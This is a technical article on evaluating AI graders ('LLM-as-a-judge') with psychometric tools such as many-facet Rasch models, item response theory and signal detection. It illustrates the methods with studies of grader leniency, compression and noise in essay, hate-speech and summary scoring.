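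The gap was wider when the task was to pick the best solution. The top-ranked solution was correct for 61% and 63% of problems with the two Qwen3 graders, and for 67% and 72% with the two GPT-OSS graders. A ceiling would have this effect because the best answers are the first to get the same score, but four graders are too few to rule out other differences between the models.

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open-weight models score texts in 27 languages on a scale of 1 to 5, under nine kinds of prompt. Most of the texts were human-written references, such as professional translations, and average scores for question answering and for these translations were above 4.5. To find out whether the graders or the texts were responsible for the high scores, they had three of the four models score real system outputs in translation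 and summarisation.

| Grader | Mean on human references | Standard deviation | Mean on system outputs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

All three graders' means fell and their standard deviations rose. The paper concludes that the narrow scores came from the choice of texts and not from an inability to discriminate. The results support the first half of that conclusion well, at least for these three graders (Gemma 3 27B did not take part in the second round). The second half needs more evidence, because a wider spread doesn't show that the worse texts got the lower scores. Random noise would also widen the spread. On a separate set of 12,565 human-rated machine translations, mostly in African languages, the graders' rank correlations with the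 human ratings were between 0.22 and 0.46, so they had only a limited ability to discriminate.

A grader that makes only crude distinctions can also have a wide spread of scores. Gemini 2.5, which scored only the system translations, had a mean of 3.20 and a standard deviation of 1.87. A grader with the same mean that gave only 1s and 5s would have a standard deviation of 1.99. Most of Gemini's scores must therefore have been at or near 1 or 5, which makes it closer to a pass-or-fail grader than its wide spread suggests.

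### Degrading outputs on purpose

Swapping one set of texts for another changes the topics, languages and styles as well as the quality. A cleaner test changes only the quality. The tester copies good outputs, introduces a known fault into each copy, such as a wrong number, a missing step or an invented fact, and has the grader score both versions without labels showing which is which. If the damaged copies get the same high scores, the quality of the originals can't explain those scores.

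Damaging outputs by different amounts helps tell the graders apart. Suppose someone damages an answer of quality 5 in four steps until its quality is 1, and each of the four graders gives every version the score it gave the answer of the same quality among the original five. B gives 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Its score stays the same at the first step and then falls by one point at each later step, as a lenient grader's should if it has a ceiling. C gives 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, so its score falls by one point and then stops changing. If the test used only the mildest damage, the scores from B, C and D would all stay the same. If it used only damage to quality 3, B and C would still look alike, because both scores would fall from 5 to 4.

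*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind on recordings of voice assistants. The test counted how often scores from an AI grader and from human raters fell by at least one point after someone introduced a defect into a clip. The AI grader caught significantly more defects in four of 48 comparisons, and the humans did in three. In the remaining 41, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. This does not establish that the AI grader was as good as people, since an interval can include zero because there were too few clips. Two raters who both miss a defect also count as equal, so the share of defects caught matters more than the comparison.

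The test needs a control because scores vary between runs. If a grader lowers the scores of 15% of undamaged copies by a point when it scores them again, then lowering the scores of 20% of damaged copies is poor evidence that it notices the damage. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives 5 percentage points, following the same logic as J. The tester should also have a person check that the edits really make the outputs worse, since deleting a redundant sentence may improve an answer.

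### Regression to the mean

A seemingly simpler test is to average the grader's scores at each level of human mark and see whether the averages rise as steeply as the marks. As with the Brazilian essays, errors in the human marks can make even a flawless grader look compressed.

Suppose 400 essays have a true quality of 2 and another 400 have a true quality of 4. In each group, a human rater scores half the essays correctly, a quarter one point too high and a quarter one point too low. A second rater scores all 800 essays with the same error rates but independent errors. A flawless grader scores every essay at its true quality, while a compressed one gives the weaker essays 2.5 and the stronger ones 3.5.

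| First rater's mark | Essays | Flawless grader's average | Compressed grader's average | Second rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |

Compared with the first rater's marks, the flawless grader appears one point too generous with the worst essays and one point too harsh with the best because of regression to the mean. Every essay the rater marked 1 has a true quality of 2, so the rater marked it too low. The flawless grader's slope is 0.67, the variance of true quality (1) divided by the variance of the first rater's marks (1.5).

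The second rater solves the problem because the first rater's errors don't affect the second rater's marks. The flawless grader matches the second rater's averages at every level, while the compressed grader is still half a point off at both ends. The second rater also makes it possible to recover the compressed grader's true slope. Against the first rater, the compressed grader's slope is 0.33 and the second rater's is 0.67, and dividing 0.33 by 0.67 gives the true slope of 0.5. Sunkavalli used this safeguard on the English essays.

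The two raters' errors must be independent. If both reward long essays regardless of quality, that shared error does not cancel out. For the same reason, a second AI grader is a poor substitute for a second person. Rao and Callison-Burch compared rubric graders on seven sets of texts with ordered ratings, and on all seven the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

Regression to the mean affects only comparisons with a noisy reference. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the average grader scores at each worker rating covered a narrower range than the ratings did. Errors in the workers' ratings could explain some of that narrowing, but not why Llama's scores were nearly all 8, since that pattern is visible in its scores alone.

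The same reasoning applies to the slopes reported by Rao and Callison-Burch. Five graders scored 258 essays by English learners from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Three were language models, and two were versions of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted score. The slopes of their scores against the human labels ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A slope of 1 is too high a benchmark, because the slope of one human rater's marks against the other's was only 0.50.

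A slope of 0.50 is too low a benchmark because it describes how one rater's marks follow another single rater's. The labels average two raters' marks, so they contain less error. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, the expected slope of a third, similar rater against that average is 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50), or about 0.67. Rounding the averages to whole levels adds some error back, so a fair benchmark is between 0.50 and 0.67. All five graders fall below that range, so they do compress their scores, though less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

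These essays also show that scores can be compressed without a ceiling effect. Of the human labels, 36.3% were at level 4 or 5, but none of the five graders gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels. The graders gave level 1 between 30 and 376 times each in about 1,550 scores, while the human raters gave it 11 times in 3,096. Raising all of one Jev version's scores by one level would increase its exact agreement with the labels from 13.4% to 50.4% but barely change the slope. The slopes also varied by trait, from 0.14 for that version on vocabulary to 0.54 for Gemini on spelling and other conventions. On conventions, one human rater's slope against the other was 0.46. Pooling the traits would hide where a grader barely responds to quality and where it does about as well as a person.

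## What does a many-facet Rasch analysis show?

A grader's average score depends both on its severity and on how good the outputs were. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the two separately, along with the difficulty of each item in the rubric. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model, for test-takers and questions, in 1960, and John Linacre set out the version with raters in 1989. A common form is

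log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − severity − threshold

P_k is the probability that the grader gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below, so the left side is the log-odds of score k rather than k−1. Each output has a quality, each grader a severity, each rubric item a difficulty, and each step on the scale a threshold. The model includes item difficulty because a high score for originality may be harder to earn than one for spelling, and thresholds because going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 3 to 4.

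All four terms are measured in logits. At zero logits the two scores are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher one by about 2.7. Because the terms are added together, making a grader one logit more lenient has the same effect on its scores as making every output one logit better.

### Leniency and information

With pass-or-fail verdicts there is only one step. If the item difficulty and the threshold are both zero, the probability of a pass is

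p = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − severity))

The table applies this formula to an output of quality 0.

| Severity | Pass rate | Information, p(1 − p) | Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.5 logits | Gap in pass rate between outputs of quality 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 | 46 points |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 | 22 points |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 226 | 4 points |

The information measures how precisely one verdict estimates the output's quality. After n independent verdicts, the standard error of the quality estimate is 1/√(n × information). The most lenient grader therefore needs about 14 times as many verdicts as the neutral one to reach the same precision, even though the model gives all three graders the same underlying ability to respond to quality. Extreme leniency can thus remove most of the information even without compression or noise.

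The most lenient grader still provides information about very poor outputs. For an output of quality −4, it has a pass rate of 0.50 and provides the maximum information of 0.25. It can separate terrible outputs from merely bad ones, which is useful only if the task produces terrible outputs.

### Fitting the model

A program such as Linacre's Facets looks for the values that make the observed scores most probable. One common method starts from rough guesses and adjusts each grader's severity until the total score the Rasch model predicts for that grader equals the total the grader gave. The program does the same for the outputs, items and thresholds, and repeats the cycle until the values barely change.

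Only differences between the terms affect the predictions, so adding one logit to every quality and every severity does not change them. The analyst therefore has to fix a zero point, usually the panel's average severity. If all the graders are equally lenient, each then has a severity of zero. To detect leniency that the whole panel shares, the analyst needs a zero point from outside the panel, for example from human raters.

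Graders must overlap on outputs for a similar reason. Suppose one grader scores outputs 1 to 100 and another scores outputs 101 to 200. If the second hundred outputs were one logit better and their grader one logit more severe, the model would predict the same scores. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a strict grader of good outputs from a lenient grader of bad ones, even if both graders used the same rubric. The two graders can share just some of their outputs, or each can share some with a third grader. In simulations by Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (*Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*), missing ratings had a negligible effect on detecting severe raters and raters whose scores cluster in the middle of the scale.

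Adjusting for severity matters most when different graders score different outputs. In the Council of Europe chapter's data on German essays, two of 18 examiners marked each essay. One candidate averaged 4.33 on a scale from 2 to 5, which rounds to level 4, but the two most severe examiners had marked that essay. The model's fair average, an estimate of the mark that examiners of average severity would give, was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. The adjustment changed the level of 17.3% of candidates.

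When every grader on a panel scores every output, as AI graders usually can, a Rasch model ranks the outputs by their total scores. In the model, an output's total contains all the information about its quality, and each grader's scores count equally towards it. The analysis can show that a grader is faulty, but it can't improve the ranking by giving that grader less weight.

### Severity estimates and their reliability

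The severities of the 18 examiners ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. The standard error of each estimate shrinks as the number of ratings grows. It was 0.15 logits for an examiner with 204 ratings and 0.30 for one with 60.

Separation reliability is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that doesn't come from measurement error. It was 0.98 for the examiners' severities, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences. A high value is undesirable for graders because it means they aren't interchangeable, but desirable for outputs because it means the panel separates them consistently.

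A panel of AI graders can separate items consistently without separating them correctly. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models score 1,600 news summaries, then fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to their scores and to those of eight human raters. The separation reliability for the summaries was 0.95 with the AI panel and 0.86 with the human panel, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The AI panel had more members, which raises reliability, as do any preferences they share. When the researchers compared the seven largest models with the three expert raters alone, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

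A grader that always gives the top score has no finite severity estimate. For 4,000 outputs of quality 0, the probability that a grader approves all of them is 26% at a severity of −8, 83% at −10 and 98% at −12. The probability keeps rising as severity falls, so no finite value fits best. Some programs penalise large values, as Cong and colleagues did, and so produce a finite estimate, but for a grader that gives only top scores, the size of the penalty would determine that estimate. By contrast, a grader that gives 3 to everything on a five-point scale gets an ordinary-looking severity if it shares its thresholds with the rest of the panel, because its total is neither the highest nor the lowest possible.

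### Infit and outfit

Fit statistics compare each score with the one that the model expects. For a single score, the standardised residual is

z = (observed score − expected score) / √(predicted variance)

Outfit is the average of z² over all of a grader's scores. Infit is the sum of the squared differences divided by the sum of the predicted variances. Both are around 1 when a grader's scores vary around their expected values as much as the model predicts. A common acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter one is 0.7 to 1.3.

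Outfit is sensitive to a few very surprising scores. If a grader scores 100 outputs and fails one that had a 98% chance of passing, that verdict alone adds 0.49 to outfit. It adds only about 0.04 to infit if the other 99 outputs each had about a 50% chance of passing. Infit responds more to many moderately surprising scores.

Noise pushes both values above 1 because it adds scatter that the model doesn't predict. If random errors double the variance of a grader's scores around their expected values, infit is 2.

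Compression can lower or raise a grader's infit. A compressed grader's scores vary less, which makes the residuals smaller, but they are also too high for bad outputs and too low for good ones, which makes the residuals larger. For example, suppose a grader gives every output a 3 on a five-point scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 logits. If the outputs are similar in quality, with half having an expected score of 2.5 and half 3.5, the grader is off by 0.5 each time. The squared difference is 0.25 and the predicted variance is about 0.5, so infit is 0.5 and the grader looks too predictable. If the outputs vary more, with expected scores of 1.6 and 4.4, the grader is off by 1.4 each time, so infit is about 5 and the grader looks erratic.

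Sources disagree on whether fit statistics can identify raters who crowd the middle of the scale. According to the Facets manual (Winsteps, *Rater misbehavior*), this habit usually brings infit and outfit noticeably below 1. Jin and Eckes (2022) concluded from simulations and a large speaking test that infit is unsuitable for identifying such raters, and that it is misleading when the scoring criteria differ greatly in difficulty. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effect Using Simulation Methods and Rasch Measurement Analysis* also found that fit statistics performed poorly in simulations. The standard deviation of a rater's scores and the correlation between expected scores and residuals both performed better. A compressed grader scores weak outputs higher than expected and strong outputs lower, so this correlation is negative whether the grader's infit is above or below 1.

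### The assumption of equal discrimination

The model has no term for discrimination. Suppose a panel scores 160 valid and 40 invalid outputs. One grader approves exactly the 160 valid ones. Another approves 128 of the valid outputs and 32 of the invalid ones, or 80% of each. Youden's J is 1 for the first grader and 0 for the second. But both approved 160 outputs, so the model gives them the same severity, and only the fit statistics can distinguish them.

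Models with a discrimination parameter estimate that difference directly, but the Council of Europe chapter explains that they fall outside the Rasch family and lose its invariance. Under a Rasch model, the difference in severity between two graders doesn't depend on which outputs they scored. If their slopes differ, one grader may be more lenient on weak outputs and the other on strong ones. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) defends the stricter approach, which treats poor fit as evidence about the raters, the questions or the concept, and not as a reason to change the model. That is reasonable when someone will investigate the misfit, but it is a poor justification for a pipeline that uses the severity estimates and ignores the misfit.

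The model's assumption that all raters discriminate equally also makes low fit values hard to interpret. A rater who follows quality more closely than the rest of the panel has smaller residuals than the model predicts, and so an infit below 1. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten AI models and two certified human raters scored 120 texts by American students of Chinese. On the overall scores, the humans had the lowest infit values, 0.58 and 0.60. Jiao, Song and Lee interpret this as a possible preference for the middle of the scale, but greater precision is at least as plausible an explanation. On each of the four writing tasks, the humans agreed with each other better than most of the models agreed with either of them. Three models, ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, had infit values between 1.36 and 1.41, which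 is consistent with noisier grading.

### Twelve AI graders of essays

Sunkavalli's audit fixed its hypotheses before collecting any scores and covered 2,377 essays. The twelve models each scored the 977 Brazilian essays three times, and eleven of them did the same for the 1,400 English essays.

On the Brazilian essays, the graders' severity differed by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale (2.72 logits), but their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

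Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader on these essays. However, the human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and generous marking there could partly explain why the other graders seem harsh. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on how generous the human marks were.

Llama's leniency did not carry over to the English essays. On all four English sets, every AI grader gave lower average scores than the two trained human raters, and Llama's were lower by 4% to 28% of the scale. Small changes to the task also affected severity. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the graders kept nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores made some graders harsher and others more lenient. Jiao and colleagues found that, within a single set of texts, DeepSeek V3 was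 lenient on whether students had completed the task (−0.30 logits) and severe on their use of language (0.54), with a standard error of 0.11 for each. A severity estimate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and task, and a developer can't reuse it when either changes.

In Sunkavalli's comparison with trained people, the two human raters of each English set differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the range across the eleven AI graders was 15% to 33% of the scale. A range across eleven graders is naturally wider than a gap between two, but the AI graders' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair. Other trained people are much less uniform than those pairs. The fair averages of the 18 German examiners ran from 3.00 to 4.23 on a scale three points wide, a spread of 41%.

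A single severity value per grader is also too simple when a grader compresses its scores, as all eleven AI graders did on two of the four English sets. Subtracting the same number from every score on those sets would still leave weak essays with scores that are too high and strong essays with scores that are too low.

The Rasch model fitted the Brazilian scores badly. Infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, which under a simple rule would indicate widespread crowding of scores in the middle of the scale. Sunkavalli attributes the values mainly to dependence between the five sub-scores, which each AI grader produced in a single reply. The Rasch model treats the sub-scores as separate pieces of evidence, but an overall impression of an essay can influence all five, a fault known as halo. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model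 also treats each rater as an independent expert and not as a "scoring machine". That assumption is a poor fit for AI graders that make the same mistakes.

Sunkavalli therefore used the model only to describe the scores and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages, which put the graders in the same order. With a complete table of scores, the averages alone would have been enough to find the severe and lenient graders.

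### Changes between model versions

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. All five changed severity by more than chance would explain.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
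| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts had no consistent direction, even within the Claude Sonnet line. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see a false decline of 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so a change in how the platform served a model could explain part of a shift, but the school would need to correct for the shift whatever its cause.

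Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement with the human marks stayed the same, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. An agreement check would therefore have caught some of the updates. Rescoring a fixed set of essays is more efficient and gives the size and direction of the change. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

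### Gains from anchor essays

Anchor essays are human-marked essays that a developer uses to estimate and remove a grader's offset. Sunkavalli tested several corrections on Brazilian essays that were not used to estimate those corrections.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset | 30 | 162 |
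| Subtract the average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

The typical error is the root mean square difference from the human marks, averaged over the graders. The first ten anchors brought most of the improvement. Fitting a line also corrects for compression, but its result was indistinguishable from that of a simple offset in this test. Matching the whole distribution did worse, because 100 essays are too few to estimate it well. None of the corrections removes a grader's disagreements about particular essays, or the errors in the human marks.

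Most of the benefit comes when scores are turned into pass/fail decisions. Judged against the human marks, with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction cut the total misclassified by more than half, to about a quarter of the essays, but the rise in wrong passes would leave anyone concerned mainly about undeserved passes worse off.

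Several other hypotheses failed or remained open. Correcting for severity did not demonstrably change which graders agreed best with the human marks. The largest reversal between two graders was 0.029 in weighted kappa, but a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguished from chance, so the test could reliably detect only large effects. Averaging three runs did not make the AI graders as accurate as people. On three of the four English sets, even the best AI grader's error was larger than the difference between the two human raters.

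When AI graders and two humans scored the same traits of the same essays, no AI grader had more halo than the human who showed more of it. An earlier comparison had suggested that AI graders had more halo than trained raters, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. Scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halved the effect. Across six cheaper models, the median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

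### Thresholds and interactions in hate-speech ratings

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to nine AI graders of social media comments. The graders answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as insult, violence and genocide, and higher scores meant more hateful content. Severity still means a tendency to give low scores, but here a grader with low severity flags comments more readily, so a user of the site would probably call it strict.

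To compare the graders with people, the study fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings. All nine graders had lower severity than the median human rater, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For any two adjacent answers to a question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful one were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag comments as hateful less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index.

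The thresholds show whether graders use the steps of a scale in order. A five-point agreement scale has four thresholds, and each should be higher than the one before. Suppose the threshold between "disagree" and "neither" is 1 and the next one, between "neither" and "agree", is −1. For a comment at zero logits, "neither" is only about a third as likely as "disagree" or "agree". It is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is, so the scale has fewer than five working categories.

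The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no general order. The graders still agreed closely on violence and dehumanisation, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance, was 0.76 and 0.72 respectively. Graders can agree closely because they all jump from one end of the scale to the other. The questions themselves may be part of the cause, since the dataset's creators had already merged the answers to each of the three into two categories to make them work for human raters. Merging categories is the usual remedy for disordered thresholds. Cong and colleagues forced the thresholds into order when they fitted their model, so their results could not have shown this problem.

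A single severity figure averages over a grader's opposite tendencies on different questions. An interaction term lets severity differ for a particular question or kind of output. Of 90 combinations of grader and question, 30 had interactions statistically distinguishable from zero. Every grader applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than its general severity predicts, while most were more reluctant than predicted to identify dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, about 65% of human raters called a comment dehumanising when it told an immigrant, in profane terms, to learn the language, compared with 22% of the AI graders.

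Interactions can also expose unequal treatment. All nine graders flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicts, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the less capable models more reluctant to flag anything. With thousands of comments, even small interactions become statistically significant, so their size matters more than their number. Question order had a sizeable effect, multiplying GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring answers by 1.84.

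### Disagreement before and after removing severity

Low agreement may come from noise or from differences in severity, and a single agreement figure does not distinguish them. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, illustrates this with simulated scores. It uses a related Bayesian model, which also has terms for graders, items and interactions and gives a range of plausible values for each. The simulated AI graders were consistently harsher than the human graders, and Krippendorff's alpha for the combined panel was below zero, which could be mistaken for severe inconsistency. When the researchers removed each grader's average effect, alpha rose substantially. A developer can correct a consistent difference in severity with a few anchors, whereas noise would require a better grader or more runs.

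Real panels still disagree after such adjustments. Cong and colleagues measured how far, on average, scores fell from the model's predictions after accounting for summary quality, grader severity, the difficulty of each rating dimension and the thresholds. They called a summary hard to judge on a dimension if this distance was above the median for its panel.

| Dimension | Hard for the human panel | Hard for the AI panel |
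|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The rank correlation between the two panels' distances was only 0.09. It was no higher when the study compared the three human experts with the seven largest models, or when it left out raters with infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5. The AI graders had the most trouble with factual consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article. Large distances may also reflect poor fit of the Rasch model, so they are better for choosing which cases a person should check than for deciding which panel is right.

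## How can discrimination be measured directly?

A Rasch model assumes that all graders respond equally strongly to quality, so a difference in discrimination appears only as poor fit. The direct approach is to give each grader its own slope. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the probability that a grader approves an output is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(quality − b)))

Here b is the grader's severity and a is its discrimination. Each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of approval by 2.7 if a is 1, as in the Rasch model, but by only 1.35 if a is 0.3.

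One verdict provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about quality. This is the square of aP(1 − P), the approximate change in P per logit of quality, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the verdict. At P = 0.5, a verdict provides 0.25 units if a is 1 and 0.0225 if a is 0.3, so about eleven independent graders with a = 0.3 provide as much information as one with a = 1. Eleven AI graders would usually provide less because they share errors, like the nine that were worth about two independent votes.

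| Grader | a | b | Approves at quality −4 | At −1 | At 1 | Information at quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 2% | 27% | 73% | 0.25 |
| Neutral but weak | 0.3 | 0 | 23% | 43% | 57% | 0.0225 |
| Lenient | 1 | −4 | 50% | 95% | 99% | 0.018 |
| Nearly indiscriminate | 0.3 | −13.3 | 94% | 98% | 99% | 0.0016 |

The lenient grader and the nearly indiscriminate grader both approve 98% of outputs of quality 0, and they hardly differ on better ones. They differ substantially only on terrible outputs, where the lenient grader approves half and the nearly indiscriminate one approves almost all. Estimating a lenient grader's discrimination therefore requires outputs bad enough for it to reject.

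A grader that approves 98% of outputs regardless of quality has a = 0, and no finite b can then produce its 98% approval rate. Some models avoid this problem by replacing a(quality − b) with a × quality + c. The same grader then has a = 0 and c = 3.9.

### Graded scores

The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends the formula to scales with more than two levels:

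P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(quality − b_k)))

Each score k now has a cut-point b_k, and the probability of scoring exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values of the formula. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the model by assuming that the grader forms an impression of the output, equal to its quality plus random noise, and gives the score whose band contains that impression. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.8/a logits, or 1.8 when a is 1 and 6 when a is 0.3.

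This account fits the graders of the five answers well. Grader A has sharp impressions and evenly spaced cut-points. Grader B has the same cut-points shifted down by one point of quality. Grader C also has sharp impressions, but its cut-point for a 4 lies below the worst answer and its cut-point for a 5 lies between the third and fourth answers. The noisy grader that gave 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 could have A's cut-points and a low value of a. Grader D's cut-points may all lie below the worst answer, or its impressions may be unrelated to quality. We can't tell which from five identical scores.

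The discrimination parameter, a, therefore captures only part of how well a grader's scores distinguish quality. Grader C's scores respond weakly to quality, yet its a would be high because its cut-points are what compress its scores. Anyone who looks only at a will miss graders like C.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, also separates how well an observer perceives from where the observer sets the cut-off. It measures the first by d′, the distance between the average impressions of valid and invalid outputs in standard deviations of the noise. The selective grader from earlier approves 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones. If the noise is normal and equal for both, these rates place the two averages 1.75 and 0.67 standard deviations above the cut-off, so d′ is 1.08. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the same grader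 would approve 70% of valid outputs and 30% of invalid ones, and its J would rise from 0.21 to 0.41. Leniency alone therefore removes about half of this grader's J, which a developer who can move the cut-off can recover without a better model.

### Severity, consistency and range restriction

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, combine separate parameters for several faults in one model:

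log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = item discrimination × consistency × (quality − item difficulty − severity − the grader's own threshold for k)

The many-facet Rasch model is the special case where both multipliers are 1 and all graders share the same thresholds. Consistency is the grader's part of the slope. Each grader's own thresholds capture range restriction, the overuse of a few categories, because a grader uses a category more often as the thresholds on either side of it move apart.

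| Fault | How it appears in the parameters |
|---|---|
| Leniency | Low severity |
| Compression | A few categories with widely separated thresholds |
| Noise | Low consistency |
| Indiscriminate approval | Consistency near zero, with severity so low that high scores remain likely |

Uto and Ueno tested these parameters on people told to grade badly. In the main data, 34 university students wrote four essays each and marked one another's work on a five-level scale. Ten other students then marked the essays. Three were given 15 seconds per essay, four were told to overuse certain levels, two were told to be strict, and one was told to be lenient.

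The severity estimates matched the instructions. The lenient student had the lowest severity of all 44 markers (−0.67) but also the highest consistency of the ten (1.56), making this student a human counterpart to Grader B. The consistency estimates were harder to interpret. The hurried students scored between 1.16 and 1.34, above most of the ordinary markers, so either 15 seconds is enough for a rough ranking or the parameter did not detect their haste. Three of the four students who had to overuse certain levels had lower consistency than any ordinary marker, at 0.36 to 0.41. Forcing essays into unsuitable levels may have made their marks more erratic, but the low estimates also suggest that compression can be mistaken for noise.

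In simulations, the extra parameters helped most when many graders were faulty. Uto and Ueno generated scores from ten raters with a plain Rasch model, then corrupted the scores of six by adding random ratings and confining others to two categories. The typical error in the quality estimates was 0.21 standard deviations with the full model, 0.22 without the individual thresholds and 0.29 without the consistency parameter. Both parameters also helped on the real essays. Uto and Ueno estimated each student's ability from five randomly chosen marks, repeated this many times and correlated the estimates. The average correlation was 0.65 with the full model, 0.60 without the individual thresholds, 0.61 without the consistency parameter and 0.60 with plain averages. This test measures whether different marks lead to the same estimate, so it would not detect a bias that all the markers shared.

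Estimating extra parameters also requires more data. With 30 simulated examinees, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for severity but 0.39 for consistency, which is large for a parameter whose typical value is 1. With 100 examinees and five tasks, the consistency error fell to 0.13. AI graders can easily supply that many scores, so this requirement matters less for them than for people.

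Hierarchical rater models assume an ideal rating for each output and describe how each grader departs from it. One version builds on signal detection theory. Uto and Ueno object that these models add an unknown for every output, which makes the estimates less accurate. However, the extra layer of ideal ratings helps when the aim is to evaluate a model and not just its outputs. If 20 graders score a model's answers to the same 50 prompts, adding graders improves the estimate of how good those answers are, but not of how the model would do on other prompts. An analysis that treats every score as independent evidence about the model will overstate the precision of its results.

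*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) deals with this by adding a term for how a subject does on a particular item. It also gives each grader a bias towards particular subjects, separate from the grader's general severity and slope. Such biases made up a sizeable part of the variance in Sunkavalli's essay data, and a model without a term for them treats them as noise.

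### Seven AI graders under small changes of prompt

Choi and colleagues applied the graded response model to seven AI graders: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. Each grader scored the same outputs with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They estimated separate discrimination and cut-points for each version but assumed that an output's quality stayed the same. They rejected the partial credit model, a relative of the Rasch model, because it forces all discriminations to be equal.

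Their main measure of a grader's ability to separate outputs is marginal reliability:

reliability = variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average squared uncertainty)

They regard 0.7 as acceptable. They also compared the range of each grader's quality estimates with the human range. The range is the median estimate for the highest-scored outputs minus the median for the lowest-scored.

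| Task | Marginal reliability | AI range divided by human range |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.55–0.94 | 0.96–2.29 |
| Dialogue responses | 0.34–0.87 | 1.71–3.19 |
| Answers to user queries | 0.40–0.89 | 0.99–1.86 |
| Generated and edited images | 0.80–0.96 | 0.86–4.40 |

No grader was acceptable on every criterion when stability across prompts was included. On the image tasks, for instance, Gemini had reliabilities of at least 0.92, but its quality estimates clustered much more tightly within each score under some prompt versions than others.

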